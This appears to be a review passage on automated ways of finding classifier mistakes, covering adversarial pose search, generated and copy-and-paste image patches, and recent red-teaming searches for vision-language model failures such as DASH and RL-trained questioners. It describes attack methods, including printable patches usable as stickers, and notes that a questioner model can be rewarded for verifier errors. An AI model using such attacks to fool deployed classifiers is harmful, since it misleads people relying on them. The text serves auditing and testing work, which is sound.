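The oracle labels only the original pictures, so the mistakes on cats, dogs and footwear are mistakes on real photographs, and they would occur in use if the pool resembles what users submit. The faces are an exception, because the researchers had removed the colour from those pictures. In all three collections, however, the researchers created the conditions for the mistakes. Removing every black cat from the training set, for example, creates a large, simple blind spot, and the search may do worse on the smaller gaps in ordinary training data.

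### Sentences, sounds and proteins

The Boundary Attack works only on images. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) replaced it with an attack that uses a substitute model, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF files. They generated 50,000 artificial inputs that covered the range of each feature, recorded the classifier's confidence on them, and trained a neural network to predict that confidence. Then they followed the substitute's gradient in small steps until the original classifier changed its label. They kept the rest of the method the same.

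They tested it on SVMs that classified film sentences, speech sounds and yeast proteins, each described by between two and ten numbers. Again, they had deliberately biased the training data. They ran each search on 100 random pools of 250 inputs, with 50 labels per pool:

- On speech sounds, the new search quickly reached about twice the expected number of mistakes and stayed there. Maurer and Bennette's search caught up once it had found some mistakes to learn from.
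- On yeast proteins, every search found more mistakes than expected, because the classifier was very overconfident. The new search had the highest ratio, though it declined with more labels.
- On film sentences, the new search found about as many mistakes as expected, and the others found fewer. This classifier had little overconfidence to discover.

Here too, the oracle checked unaltered inputs. The film result shows that the method doesn't report a hidden weakness in every classifier. But the tests were small. The yeast collection had only 490 test examples, so its 100 pools must have overlapped heavily.

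Bennette and colleagues expect the substitute to work less well when the inputs have many more features. They also left out data with categories, such as a person's occupation, because it isn't clear what a small change to a category would be. Reviewers asked whether the search would work on a classifier with a defence against adversarial examples, but the researchers had no time to test this. A defence that makes every input harder to flip could remove the differences that the search relies on.

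### Turning the object

Both versions of Adversarial Distance can find only mistakes that are already in the pool. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made new pictures instead, using 3D models of 30 objects related to traffic, such as a school bus and a street sign. Their program could choose only six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation. Graphics software then drew the object against a plain background. The object's shape and surface stayed the same, so in principle every picture showed a recognisable thing from some angle and distance.

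Google's Inception-v3 network correctly labelled 83% of the pictures that showed the objects from common viewpoints. When the program chose poses at random, the network's median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Rotating an object 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to cause a mistake.

Random poses make an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, so the 3.09% does not estimate accuracy in use. Alcorn and colleagues consider it an ill-posed task to classify an object in an arbitrary pose. Many of the mistakes were also known unknowns, meaning that the network made them with low confidence. Its typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, although it also made mistakes with a confidence of 0.7 or more throughout the range of poses.

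Following a gradient helped less here than it does with pixels, because a pose is set by only six numbers and random guesses cover much of that space. When the goal was a pose that would produce a particular wrong label, random search typically succeeded in 78% of attempts, and following an estimated gradient succeeded in 92%.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that mistakes transfer almost perfectly from Inception-v3 to AlexNet, which misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this result is hardly evidence that the two networks share particular mistakes. The figures for YOLOv3, a network that locates objects, are more informative. It correctly classified 24.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 and 81% of poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

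They checked in two ways whether such mistakes happen outside the graphics software. First, they collected 150 photographs from the Internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered 3D models of the objects in the same poses. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings. But the network misclassifies nearly all random poses, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. When the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture, the network labelled about 45% of the renderings correctly, so the pose alone often didn't explain the mistake.

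Second, they filmed four real objects: a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. The network misclassified each one in some frames taken from strange angles. This is the better check because it shows that the mistakes occur with a real camera. How often they would occur on a road depends on how often a car's camera sees objects from such angles, which neither check measured.

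Retraining a classifier on its mistakes helped little with new objects. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of the 30 objects, and its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned to recognise those particular 3D models rather than how vehicles look from unusual angles.

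### Patches that people can describe

A developer can act on a description of a mistake, such as "the classifier mislabels buses seen from below", but not on a pattern of tiny pixel changes. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) therefore built their attacks with BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers. They changed values inside one of those layers so that the generator drew a small patch, which they pasted over one sixteenth of a photograph. They optimised the patch to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label to many photographs of the same class, wherever the patch was placed. Patches that work this widely are more likely to reveal something general about the classifier, and patches from a generator tend to contain recognisable shapes.

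A patch designed to make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured balls. The patch might have worked because the network associates flies with coloured balls near a bee, or because of a hidden pattern in the patch's pixels. To find out which, Casper and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original photograph a bee with 55% confidence, and labelled the altered one a fly with 97% confidence. This supports the first explanation, because the traffic light contained no computed pattern.

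They call such a test a copy-and-paste attack. For most of their examples they tried at most ten natural patches, and they published the six photographs, out of 50, on which the patches worked best. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. In a separate test, they printed ten of their strongest generated patches and photographed each beside nine real objects. The network's average confidence in the wrong label they had targeted was 0.31. An attacker could use such a patch as a sticker, but it would not appear in a scene by accident.

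People had designed the earlier copy-and-paste attacks by hand, as *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) points out. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search:

1. Generate ten patches that make pictures of one class look like another to the network.
2. Compare the network's internal values for these patches with its values for 265,457 natural pictures.
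3. Keep the 300 most similar natural pictures, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's ten most probable labels.
4. Paste them into 50 photographs of the first class and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

The search reproduced all nine earlier attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of. It also found that the network labels an envelope a carton when a cat is added, and a tandem bicycle a tricycle when young children are on it. The researchers attribute these two errors to biases in the training data. Other errors, such as black and white birds producing the label "killer whale", seem to come from the way the network represents pictures.

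They then applied the search to 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% produced the target label in at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of control patches cut from pictures of the target class itself. The patches of unrelated things worked two thirds as often as the controls, even though a piece of a carton pasted onto an envelope really is evidence of a carton. But the control doesn't show how much the generated patches helped the search. Measuring that would require a comparison with random pictures of other things, screened in the same way.

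The search nearly failed when the classes were dissimilar. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as vehicles, signs or traffic lights, because a car that makes this mistake could fail to recognise a pedestrian. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches caused the intended mistake on at least half of the photographs.

The evidence comes from squares pasted at random positions, with edges and sizes that a camera wouldn't produce. Some of these mistakes could still plausibly occur in use, since cats sit on envelopes. The obvious check is to collect or take photographs of the same combinations, as Stock and Cisse did with basketball. Casper and colleagues leave tests on deployed systems to future work.

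### Generators and language models since 2025

Newer image generators can draw a whole scene, but an auditor then needs to know what the scene shows. When nothing limits how much a picture can be changed, its original label may no longer be correct. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for having people judge these adversarial pictures. Its tests include three attacks that use diffusion models, the type of generator behind many recent image tools.

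Another solution is to use the generated picture only as a search query. *DASH* (2025) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. It looks for cases where a model reports an object that isn't in the picture, such as a dining table. One version generates pictures that cause this mistake, and another has a language model write text queries. *DASH* then searches ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for real pictures that match. It keeps those in which the model reports the object but a separate object detector doesn't find it. It then retrieves similar pictures to see whether the mistake recurs, and sorts the results into clusters.

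The mistakes that *DASH* reports are on real images, which answers the main objection to generated pictures. It also reports them in clusters, which are better evidence of a blind spot than a single picture. The remaining weakness is the oracle, an object detector that can overlook a dining table and so count a model's correct answer as a mistake. *DASH* acknowledges this risk and tests for it.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an automated agent that combines several kinds of evidence. The agent forms hypotheses about which visual attributes a classifier relies on. It can test them by generating new pictures, or by editing one picture and comparing the classifier's confidence before and after. It can also retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures on which the classifier is most confident. The edits isolate a cause, while the ImageNet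 pictures show how the classifier behaves on real photographs. However, the pictures on which the classifier is most confident are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Two methods search for questions that vision-language models answer wrongly. *FuzzingRL* (2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. It rewords questions without changing their meaning, adds plausible but unsupported details, and asks about scenes that contradict common expectations. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to take a picture and write questions about it that the model under test will answer wrongly. A third model, the verifier, judges the answers and supplies the reward.

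Rewording is the most natural of these changes, since different users will phrase the same question differently. Questions that a model is trained to write for a reward need a further check, because users may never ask anything like them. Training also makes the verifier's errors matter more. If the verifier marks a correct answer wrong, the questioner gets the same reward as for exposing a real failure and learns to write more questions like that one. People would have to check a sample of the supposed failures before a developer could rely on them.
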